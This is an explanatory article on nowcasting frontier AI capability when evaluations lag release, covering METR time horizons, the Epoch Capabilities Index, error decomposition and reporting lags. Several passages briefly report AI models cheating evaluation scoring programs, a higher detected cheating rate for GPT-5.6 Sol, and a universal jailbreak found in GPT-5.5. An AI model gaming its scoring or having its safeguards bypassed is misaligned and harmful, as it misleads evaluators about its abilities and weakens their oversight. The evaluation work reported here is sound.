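# Uncertainty in estimates of current frontier AI capabilities when evaluations lag behind release

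## What an estimate of present AI capability is, and why it is late

An estimate of present AI capability describes what the best AI system can do today. Researchers give a system a set of tasks, score its attempts and publish a number, which forecasters use as their starting point. The number is always somewhat old because testing takes weeks, and a developer can have a finished system for months before anyone outside the company tries it.

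The best-known numbers of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that plots how long a task each AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with the chart. On 2 April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave its highest figure as about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. METR had already tested a stronger model by that date, but anyone using the published figure could reasonably have concluded that the best system completed 12-hour software tasks about half the time.

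### Four dates in the life of a model

The stronger model was Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic. METR tested an early version of it in March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other organisations as partners. Anthropic gave the model to the partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but not to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, noted the same day that Anthropic had withheld a general-purpose model because it was good at finding security flaws, to give the software industry time to prepare. METR published its result on 8 May, as a point labelled "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

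A model has at least four relevant dates: when it first exists, when its developer releases it, when somebody tests it and when the tester publishes the result. Their order can vary. Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February and its result was published on 20 February, but Mythos Preview was tested before it was announced and never had a general release. METR published the Mythos Preview result 31 days after the announcement and between 38 and 68 days after the test, depending on which day in March the test took place. METR labelled the version it tested "early", so it may have differed from the one that the partners later used.

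Part of the delay is the time it takes to run an evaluation. METR first sets up access to a new model and learns how it behaves. Its staff then try the model on a small set of practice tasks to find a software harness that suits it (the tools and control loop through which the model acts), a step called elicitation. After that they start the full test, which has six attempts at each task and about a thousand runs in all. The runs should take a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. Several people then review suspicious runs to check whether the model cheated the scoring program instead of solving the task. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. It also has a small staff and skips some models, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

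### Nowcast and forecast

Every statement about capability describes a particular date and relies on evidence that runs up to a particular date. A forecast describes a future date, while a nowcast describes today using evidence that ends some time before. Economists use the word "nowcast" for estimates such as the current quarter's output, made before the official figures exist.

On 2 April 2026, the newest models with a published METR result were Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released 56 days earlier, on 5 February. Two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were already on sale, but METR did not publish their results until the middle of April. Anyone estimating what the best system could do on 2 April therefore had to make an assumption about those 56 days, which is nowcasting. A forecast made that day for the end of the year had to cover the same 56 days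 plus the nearly nine months that remained. If the forecaster treated the 12-hour result as current, the forecast used a starting point from early February as if it were from April.

### The public frontier and the existing frontier

"The current frontier" can mean either the public frontier or the existing frontier. The public frontier is the highest capability among systems that outsiders can use on a given date. The existing frontier is the highest capability among all systems that exist on that date, including those that developers have kept secret.

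METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents evaluations of public models. An earlier METR report, published on 5 November, covers an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that all three scored better than any model the public had seen. An estimate in late October of what the best AI system could do might therefore have been right for public models but well below what the best existing model could do.

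Including internal models also changes the apparent speed of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that adding them raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

An estimate cannot be checked unless it says whether it describes the public frontier or the existing frontier, because its author can always pick the more favourable comparison. If "12 hours" describes the public frontier on 2 April, it should be compared with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and whatever else was then on sale. The comparison must also include Mythos Preview, and any other system that a company had finished but not released, if the estimate describes the existing frontier.

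Mythos Preview also shows that the line between the public frontier and the existing frontier can be blurred. More than 50 outside organisations could use it in April. METR included it on a page that it describes as covering public frontier models, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps its own index of model capability, does not list it among the releases of April 2026. Epoch AI's record of successive leaders goes from GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The reference site mythos.one describes Fable 5 as the publicly available form of Mythos, but says that it hands high-risk requests to an older and weaker model. So even after June the public could use less than the full system in cybersecurity, the field for which Anthropic had held it back. It is sensible to count a system towards the public frontier only when any customer can get it, and to count access by invitation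 towards the existing frontier.

Access can shrink as well as grow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that Project Glasswing was extended to about 150 more organisations. Mythos 5 was then released to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable to all customers, and returned for a set of US organisations after the government approved. The model existed throughout these changes in access, which are another reason to date an estimate of what outsiders can use.

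### What the time horizon measures

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure behind METR's chart. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings it uses expert estimates instead. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

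p(L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log₂ L)))

Here L is the time a human needs to complete a task, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are fitted parameters. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals 0.5, which is 2 to the power a/b. The 80% horizon, where p equals 0.8, is always shorter, by a factor that depends on b, the steepness of the curve. Suppose that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at the 50% horizon, two to one at half that length, and four to one, or 80%, at a quarter of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours.

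The hours in a model's time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a human. Readers often mistake a two-hour horizon for the time a model can work unsupervised, or think it means the model can do anything a person does in two hours. But AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, and their success varies among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

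The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. That is below 50%, on tasks far shorter than the 12-hour horizon METR had published for a model released in February. Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But the two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, and METR has long said that its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in the time than to what someone who knows the project could do. The gap is a reason to specify which tasks an estimate covers, but it does not make the horizon wrong as a measure of the tasks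 in METR's suite.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are informative for only a short while, because scores don't distinguish models well when they are all near zero or all near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce all the observed scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

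Epoch AI currently fits the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and it drops any model with fewer than four scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. METR's time horizons are one of the 59 inputs, so agreement between the ECI and the METR chart is not quite independent confirmation.

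### Straight lines and doublings

Researchers like both measures partly because progress on them has looked steady. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so METR plots them on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which METR estimated in January 2026 at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

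A straight line is convenient for nowcasting because one can extend it from the last measured model to today, but it is doubtful that equal steps along it are equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

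A statement such as "this model was a big leap" needs a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. In the view of Lewis (2026, *General capability*), no measure of AI capability has such a scale. This seems right about big leaps, but it matters less for nowcasts. Estimating what METR would measure for a model it has not yet tested only requires that METR's results stay on trend for a few more months. A doubling in that estimate means a doubling of task length on METR's suite, and any claim that the model has become "twice as capable" needs a separate argument.

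### How the answer of 12 hours could be wrong

The answer of 2 April 2026 had problems besides delay. The underlying measurement was imprecise. As Lee noted, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few harder tasks to establish an upper limit. Mythos Preview also had a wide interval, and its estimate was at the edge of what the suite can measure, which METR puts at 16 hours. An analyst could have estimated the missing GPT-5.4 result from the model's scores on other benchmarks, but that inference would have added its own error. A careful reader could have known that a stronger model existed, since Fortune had reported on 26 March that a data leak had exposed Claude Mythos, and Anthropic had confirmed that it was testing the model, but METR's result for it was still five weeks away. Extrapolating the 12-hour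 estimate over the missing 56 days also requires a rate of progress, which is itself uncertain. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 16 hours for 2 April, and one of 89 days gives almost 19.

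## How nowcast error is separated from forecast error

A forecaster who started from METR's published 12 hours on 2 April 2026 would probably have made too low a forecast for the end of the year, even with a perfect growth rate. The growth rate might also have been wrong, and the final error alone would not show how much came from each mistake. On a logarithmic scale, the final error is exactly the sum of the two, so anyone who later learns the true starting level can separate them.

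### The error identity

Let the level of capability be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in hours. A horizon of 8 hours has level 3, 16 hours has level 4, and each doubling adds one. A forecast is an estimated level today plus a predicted change, and the level that capability later reaches is the true level today plus the actual change. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast gives:

forecast error = (estimated level today − true level today) + (predicted change − actual change)

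A forecast's error has two parts. The nowcast error is the gap between the estimated and true levels today, and the growth error is the gap between the predicted and actual change. This split is arithmetic, so it applies to guesses as well as fitted curves, provided that the forecaster states a starting level. When levels are measured in hours, the errors multiply. If the estimated starting level and the predicted growth factor are each half their true values, the forecast is a quarter of the true value.

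Nobody observes true capability, so a scorer has to compare the forecast with a published figure that has an error of its own:

scored error = nowcast error + growth error − error in the published figure

The error in the published figure has a minus sign because a figure that is too low makes the forecast look too high. Suppose a forecaster puts today's best model at 8 hours when it is really at 16, and predicts three doublings over the next year when only two occur. The forecast and the true value are both 64 hours, because the nowcast error of minus one doubling cancels the growth error of plus one. If an evaluator then publishes 32 hours for the best model at the end of that year, the forecast looks one doubling too high even though it was right.

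The nowcast error and the growth error are often correlated, because both come from the same few results. A forecaster with no result for the newest models extends the last measured level to today at some growth rate, then uses the same rate for the months ahead. If that rate is too high, both the estimated level and the predicted change will be too high. The last measured result also affects the rate, because it sits at the end of the trend line, where an unusually high result makes the line steeper. A single such result can therefore raise both the starting level and the slope.

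The correlation can also be negative. Some forecasters take today's level from the latest published result but read the year-end level off a trend line. If the published result is out of date, their starting level is too low, and their predicted change is too high by the same amount because it is the difference between the two levels.

The error in the published figure can also be correlated with the nowcast error. If METR's task suite overstated every model's horizon by 50%, the overstatement would be in both the starting level and the outcome, so it would not affect the score. A forecaster could then have a good record of predicting METR's results and still be wrong about what AI can do in ordinary work. In the calculations below, "true level" means the horizon METR would find with a very large number of tasks like its present ones, so the calculations do not address what AI can do in ordinary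 work.

### The variance under a steady trend

The identity splits an error after the event. To judge beforehand how large each part is likely to be, a forecaster needs a model of progress. In the simplest one, the level rises by a constant amount each month plus a random surprise. The variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation, or sd) is then:

variance = s_L² + k² · s_g² + k · s_u²

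Here k is the number of months from the release of the last measured model to the date the estimate describes. The standard deviations are s_L for the error in that model's measured level, s_g for the error in the monthly growth rate, and s_u for the unforeseen part of one month's change.

The growth-rate term has k² because an error in the estimated rate adds the same amount to the forecast error every month. After ten months, this error is ten times as large as after one month, and its variance is a hundred times as large. Monthly surprises are independent and partly cancel, so their variances add, and their combined variance after ten months is ten times that of one month. The measurement error in the starting level doesn't change with the forecast horizon.

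The growing part of this formula also appears in research on other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives the distribution of forecast errors at each horizon from a geometric random walk, in which each period's proportional change is an average rate plus a random shock.

Since k is counted from a past release date, the same formula covers nowcasts and forecasts. A nowcast made three months after the last measured model's release has k = 3, and a forecast made that day for six months ahead has k = 9. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2008) likewise uses a single equation for the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) h quarters ahead, with h = 0 for the nowcast.

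### An illustrative calculation

In this illustrative example, s_L is 1.02 doublings, growth is 0.25 doublings a month (one doubling every four months) with an s_g of 0.06, and s_u is 0.25. The developer released the last measured model three months ago.

| Date described | k | Variance from level | Variance from growth rate | Variance from surprises | Total variance | Sd in doublings | Factor for one sd |
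|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Six months ahead | 9 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| Two years ahead | 27 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 1.69 | 5.35 | 2.31 | 5.0 |

The last column raises 2 to the power of the sd to convert it into a factor of task length. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true horizon today has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the estimate. If the last measured horizon was 12 hours, three months of growth give an estimate of about 20 hours today, with a two-in-three range of 9 to 44 hours. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.6 either way for today, 4.8 for six months ahead and 14 for two years ahead.

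The nowcast variance is about two thirds of the six-month forecast variance and under a quarter of the two-year forecast variance, so much of the uncertainty in a six-month forecast is uncertainty about the present. The identity gives the same six-month total, with 1.26 from the nowcast error, 0.50 from the growth error and 0.13 from the correlation between them. The errors are correlated because the same uncertain growth rate applies to the past three months and the next six.

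If evaluators published results on the day of release, the sd of the nowcast would fall from 1.12 to 1.02. If they kept the three-month delay but halved the measurement error, it would fall to 0.69, or a factor of 1.6 in task length. So with these inputs, a more precise evaluation would help the nowcast far more than a faster one. Either change would reduce the factor for a two-year forecast only from 5.0 to about 4.4.

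Measurement error is the most important input for the nowcast, and an sd of 1.02 doublings is plausible. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an sd of about 0.95 doublings if it is treated as a 95% interval. But the interval extends about 2.5 doublings above the 12-hour estimate and only 1.3 below it, so a symmetrical calculation understates how much higher the true time horizon could be.

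The table shows errors against the true values, and errors against a published figure will usually be larger. If the evaluator measures the six-month outcome as imprecisely as the starting level, and the two measurement errors are independent, the standard deviation of the scored error rises from 1.38 to 1.71.

### When the trend model fails

The formula omits any correlation between the measured level and the growth rate, although an unusually high last result can raise both. An illustrative correlation of 0.5 would raise the sd slightly for today, from 1.12 to 1.20, and more for two years ahead, from 2.31 to 2.65. The one-sd factor at two years would rise from 5.0 to 6.3. A forecaster who fits a line through a handful of models and extends it from the last one should therefore add a term for this correlation.

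The uncertainty in the growth rate, s_g, also depends on the sd of the monthly surprises, s_u. A rate averaged over n independent monthly changes has an sd of s_u divided by the square root of n, so an s_u of 0.25 and an s_g of 0.06 imply about 17 months of history. A longer record would reduce s_g only if the underlying rate had stayed the same throughout.

The assumption of smooth change is harder to fix, because the frontier stays flat until someone releases a record-setting model, and then it jumps. Suppose that such releases come at random, once every four months on average, and that each adds exactly one doubling. Average growth is still 0.25 doublings a month, but the sd of one month's change is now 0.5, twice the figure in the example, and the nowcast sd rises from 1.12 to 1.35. There is a 47% chance that no record-setting model has been released in the three months since the last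 measured model. The trend estimate of 0.75 doublings is an average over the possible outcomes (none, one, two or more), so actual progress can't equal it.

Public release dates help forecasters estimate the public frontier. If no developer has released a plausible record-setter since the last measured model, the best estimate is that model's level, and adding three months of trend growth would be a mistake. If a developer has released one, the forecaster should add the likely size of a jump, which may be well over 0.75 doublings. The existing frontier has no equivalent public dates, so the average over possible jumps is often the best available estimate.

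### Vintages and re-run forecasts

Economists have measured nowcast error separately from forecast error for decades, because official statistics come out late and are then revised. To do so, they first had to recover what forecasters knew at the time. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes an archive of US data vintages that begins in November 1965. Each vintage contains the figures available on the 15th of the middle month of a quarter. Croushore and Stark had spent eight years collecting the data, partly because old publications did not always include the release dates of revisions.

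In such an archive, each column is a vintage and each row is the period a figure describes, so a row shows how the estimate for one period changed over time. US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the first release, 9.6% in the February 1981 vintage and 5.0% in the May 2000 vintage. Averages over longer periods change too. Business investment growth in the first half of the 1990s was 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage but 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, largely because the government had changed how it calculated the figure.

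With an archive of data vintages, an analyst can redo an old forecast using corrected data. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2001) applied a simple model that predicts output growth from its own recent values to every available vintage. For the first quarter of 1970, they used 119 vintages of the data for 1947 to 1969, and the forecasts ranged from 1.13% to 2.87%. For the last quarter of 1975, the forecasts ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%. Revisions alone produced the spread within each set, since only the vintage differed.

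*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) describes three ways a data revision can change a forecast. The revision changes the values put into the model, it changes the coefficients estimated from past data, and it can lead the forecaster to choose a different model. To isolate the nowcast error, an analyst should keep the original model and coefficients and replace only the starting values with revised ones. The resulting change in the forecast is the part due to the starting point, and the remaining error is growth error.

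An error in the starting value lasts longer when the series is more persistent. In the model that Stark and Croushore analyse, the forecast is a weighted sum of recent values, so an error in one of those values affects the forecast in proportion to that value's weight. If the weight on last quarter's growth is 0.3, an error in that figure shrinks to 9% of its size after two quarters. But a model released next year builds on today's capability level, so the weight on that level is one, and an error in it remains in full two years later. Stark and Croushore cite a similar contrast in economics, Howrey's finding that revisions affect forecasts of the level of output more than forecasts of its growth rate.

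Economists disagree about how much data revisions affect forecast accuracy. Cole found in 1969 that forecasts from preliminary data had twice the error of forecasts from revised data, whereas Trivellato and Rettore found much smaller effects in 1986. Croushore and Stark compared forecasts of output growth over the next four quarters, using the August 1999 vintage as the outcome. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points for forecasts from real-time data and 2.40 for forecasts from revised data, so correcting the starting values did not improve accuracy. Croushore and Stark suggest that the errors of their simple model may have been so large that revisions made little difference. The gap was wider over separate five-year periods, at around 0.2 points.

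Their choice of outcome mattered more. The typical error rose from 2.38 to 2.67 when they scored the real-time forecasts against figures published one year after the forecast period, and to 2.80 when they used the last vintage before the next comprehensive revision. The forecasts were identical in all three cases, so the whole difference came from the error in the published figure, the third term of the identity.

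Without vintages, an analyst can also badly overrate a method. Croushore shows that the US index of leading indicators, which was supposed to warn of recessions, was still rising in the September 1974 vintage, ten months after a recession had begun. The Commerce Department later changed how it built the index, and in the December 1989 vintage the index appears to predict that recession well. An analyst who tested it only on the later data would have wrongly concluded that it had warned of the recession at the time.

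Giannone and colleagues measured how error in estimates of GDP growth increases with the forecast horizon. They used about 200 monthly series, some of which run up to the current month while others stop a month or two earlier, a pattern they call the "jagged edge" of the data. Their method condenses the series into a few common factors and gives no weight to missing values, so it can use the newest figures before the slower series are updated. For 1995 to 2004, they divided its squared errors by those of a naive forecast of constant growth. The ratio was 0.91 for the current quarter, 1.05 for the next quarter and 1.18 four quarters ahead. A ratio below one means the method did better than the naive forecast, so the monthly data improved only the estimate for the current quarter.

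They also recalculated the nowcast after each new batch of data. Its uncertainty fell through the quarter, and it fell most with a batch that included a business survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the first data in each month to describe that same month. In an earlier version of the work, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005), Giannone, Reichlin and Small separated the contribution of each release's timeliness from that of its economic content. But for most series they had only the data of March 2005, from which they removed later observations to imitate what forecasters would have had. Their results therefore include the effect of missing data but omit most of the effect of revisions.

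### News or noise

When a statistical office revises a first estimate, people who use first estimates want to know whether to adjust the next one. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two extreme cases. In one, the first estimate equals the final figure plus measurement error, or noise, which the revision removes. In the other, the first estimate is the best possible forecast of the final figure, and the revision adds news that nobody had at the time.

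The two cases produce different patterns in the data. Here p is the first (preliminary) estimate, f is the final figure, and r = f − p is the revision.

- With noise, p = f + u, where the error u is unrelated to f. The revision is then −u. It is correlated with the first estimate but not with the final figure, and first estimates vary more than final ones.
- With news, f = p + v, where v is unrelated to anything known when the office published p. The revision is then v. It is correlated with the final figure but not with the first estimate, and final figures vary more than first ones.

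Mankiw and Shapiro applied the test to 28 quarters of US gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure of output, from 1976 to 1982. The revisions were so large that when the preliminary estimate showed no growth in a quarter, a user could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. The revisions looked like news. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, and neither the first estimates nor interest rates nor stock returns predicted the revisions. Mankiw and Shapiro warn that a real pattern would be hard to detect in so small a sample.

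Early figures for the US money stock, by contrast, behaved like the true series plus noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference may come from how the agencies worked. The staff who estimated GNP met to judge and adjust their figures before release. The Federal Reserve both measured and controlled the money stock, so it may have been reluctant to use discretion in its estimates.

The result of the test helps a user decide how to treat a surprising figure. If revisions are news, the user should accept the figure as it stands. If they are noise, the user should move it part of the way towards what other evidence suggests. Suppose the trend puts a new AI model at 16 hours, with an sd of 0.5 doublings, and an evaluation gives 32 hours, with a measurement sd of 1.02 doublings. Weighting each by its precision gives about 18 hours, because the evaluation is much less precise. If the evaluator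 had already taken the trend into account, the user should keep the estimate of 32 hours.

The errors in METR's horizon estimates are probably noise. Mankiw and Shapiro expected measurement error wherever an agency assembles its source data without using the patterns that link them over time, and METR fits each model's curve only to that model's own results. If so, record horizons would need the largest correction, because the highest of several noisy results is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. This argument rests on METR's method, and the test has yet to confirm it on revisions of AI figures.

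### What carries over to AI

The same identity applies to AI, and anyone can build an archive of vintages by saving dated copies of METR's results or the Epoch Capabilities Index. They can later re-run a forecast from a corrected starting value. If a forecaster started from a time horizon of 12 hours and later evidence puts the level on that date at 18 hours, the re-run forecast is 1.5 times the original at every future date, and the nowcast contributed 0.58 doublings to the original error. AI data also have a jagged edge, since release dates and scores on quick benchmarks usually come out before a METR result.

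The statistical tests carry over less well because there are so few models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found METR horizons for 26. Only seven had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's suite. Mankiw and Shapiro thought a sample four times that size was small. Costa tested whether the new version had changed all seven horizons by the same factor or had stretched the scale. With seven systems, the test had a good chance of detecting a stretch only if it was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems.

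The results are also not independent of one another. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record, so an error in its tasks or scoring would affect most of them. Making many artificial forecasts from past dates does not solve this dependence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests forecasting methods this way on a range of technologies, and notes that the forecast errors for any single technology are not independent. AI has one frontier, and two forecasts of it made a month apart share nearly all their data and most of the outcome.

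AI capability also has no agreed final figure. An early estimate of GNP leaves out surveys and tax records that the statistical office receives later, so there is reason to trust the revised figure more. The office also changes its definitions from time to time, so Mankiw and Shapiro used a series with constant definitions to keep those changes out of their test. A later figure for an AI model usually comes from a different set of tasks or a refitted scale. It may be better than the earlier figure, but it has its own measurement error, so the difference between the two combines both errors with the effect of the change in tasks or scale.

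An evaluator could remove part of that mixture by running old models again on each new suite, under both the old and the new scoring rules. Forecasters can address another part by specifying in advance which figure they will be scored against, such as METR's first published result for a model or the value on its page one year later. Croushore and Stark support choosing an early vintage on the grounds that forecasters arguably should not have to predict changes in a statistical office's methods. The same reasoning seems fair for a forecast of a METR result. A forecast of capability itself has to be scored against the best later estimate, including any improvement in the test, and that score will be less certain.

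## The delay between a model's release and its published evaluation

A nowcast becomes less certain with each month since the last measured model's release (k counts these months in the variance formula). How large k gets depends on how fast evaluators test models and publish results. The reporting lag for a model is the time between its release and its addition to the dated log on METR's time horizons page.

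### METR's lags since August 2025

The table covers the main commercial models in the log as of 13 August 2026, plus four leading models that had no result by then. Each release date is the date of the developer's announcement.

| Model | Released | METR result | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 |
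| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | none | over 100 |
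| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | none | over 112 |
| Grok 4.3 | spring 2026 | none | over 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | none | over 65 |

GPT-5's entry in the log is dated one day before its release, so its delay appears as zero in the table. METR opened the page only on 6 February 2026, so the earlier dates must refer to results it first published elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview is absent because it never had a general release.

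The lags have grown. Of the five models released up to 19 November 2025, four had a result within a day. For the ten released since then, the shortest wait was 15 days. On 13 August, the newest generally available model with a METR figure was GPT-5.4, released 161 days earlier.

METR's next evaluations of public models came out on 20 November, in the post by Kinniment and colleagues, who describe the capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Any model that received its first time horizon there would no longer be unmeasured, but the lag would be long, at 211 days for GPT-5.5 and 164 days for Claude Fable 5. By late November, the leading models were newer releases, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi compares in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The nine benchmarks that thezvi lists from OpenAI's launch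 graphs do not include METR's time horizon.

### Where the time goes

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, although the test runs should take only about a day. Some of the remaining time is spent getting access to the model. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model with downloadable weights, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because METR keeps its tasks private, retains no data.

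METR's staff next work on elicitation, using a development set of tasks kept separate from the test set. They choose among several harnesses, including developer-built ones such as Claude Code and Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Skipping this step would save days, but a poor harness could lead METR to underestimate a strong model.

Each run in the main test continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure fails or a task is broken. After the runs, it checks whether the token limit was high enough. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring program, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide the new scores. A model that often cheats therefore takes longer to evaluate than one that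 fails without cheating.

If all this takes two weeks, it accounts for nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's lag but less than a fifth of Gemini 3 Pro's 77 days. Gemini 3 Pro probably spent the rest of that time in a queue. METR was also replacing its task suite that winter. It announced the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January 2026 and added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week, so it may have been waiting for the new suite before publishing either result.

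### Testing before release

An evaluator with early access can do all this work before the launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation and risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR carried out before OpenAI released the model, and the log shows the result on release day. The work started earlier but did not necessarily take less time.

Early access can come with conditions on what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. A developer with this power could delay or block a result it disliked. OpenAI evidently did not block unfavorable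 findings here, since the summary reports a higher rate of detected cheating than METR had found in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

Early tests may also cover a different configuration from the one customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cyber results for GPT-5.5 when OpenAI released it. The model was the strongest AISI had seen on individual cyber tasks, and it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In six hours, AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards on any request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not properly verify the final configuration.

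GPT-5.5 had a lag of about zero days for AISI's cyber tests and more than 112 days for METR's time horizon. Anyone who quotes a reporting lag should therefore name the evaluator and the measure as well as the model. Someone estimating current capabilities while waiting for METR's result can use the cyber results, but this means inferring one kind of ability from another.

### Why averaging completed lags gives too low a figure

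On 2 April 2026, METR's average lag for models released in the first quarter was 15 days. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had results by then, and both had taken 15 days. Two weeks later, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro added, the average was 30 days. The average rose because the evaluations that took longer were not yet published on 2 April, not because METR had slowed down in between.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count recent cases of a disease, because doctors and laboratories report some cases weeks after the illness began. They arrange the counts in a reporting triangle, with a row for each period of onset and a column for each length of delay. Here is the equivalent for METR's results as of 2 April 2026.

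| Released | Result in 0–30 days | 31–60 days | 61–90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| October–December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| January–March 2026 | 2 | incomplete | incomplete |

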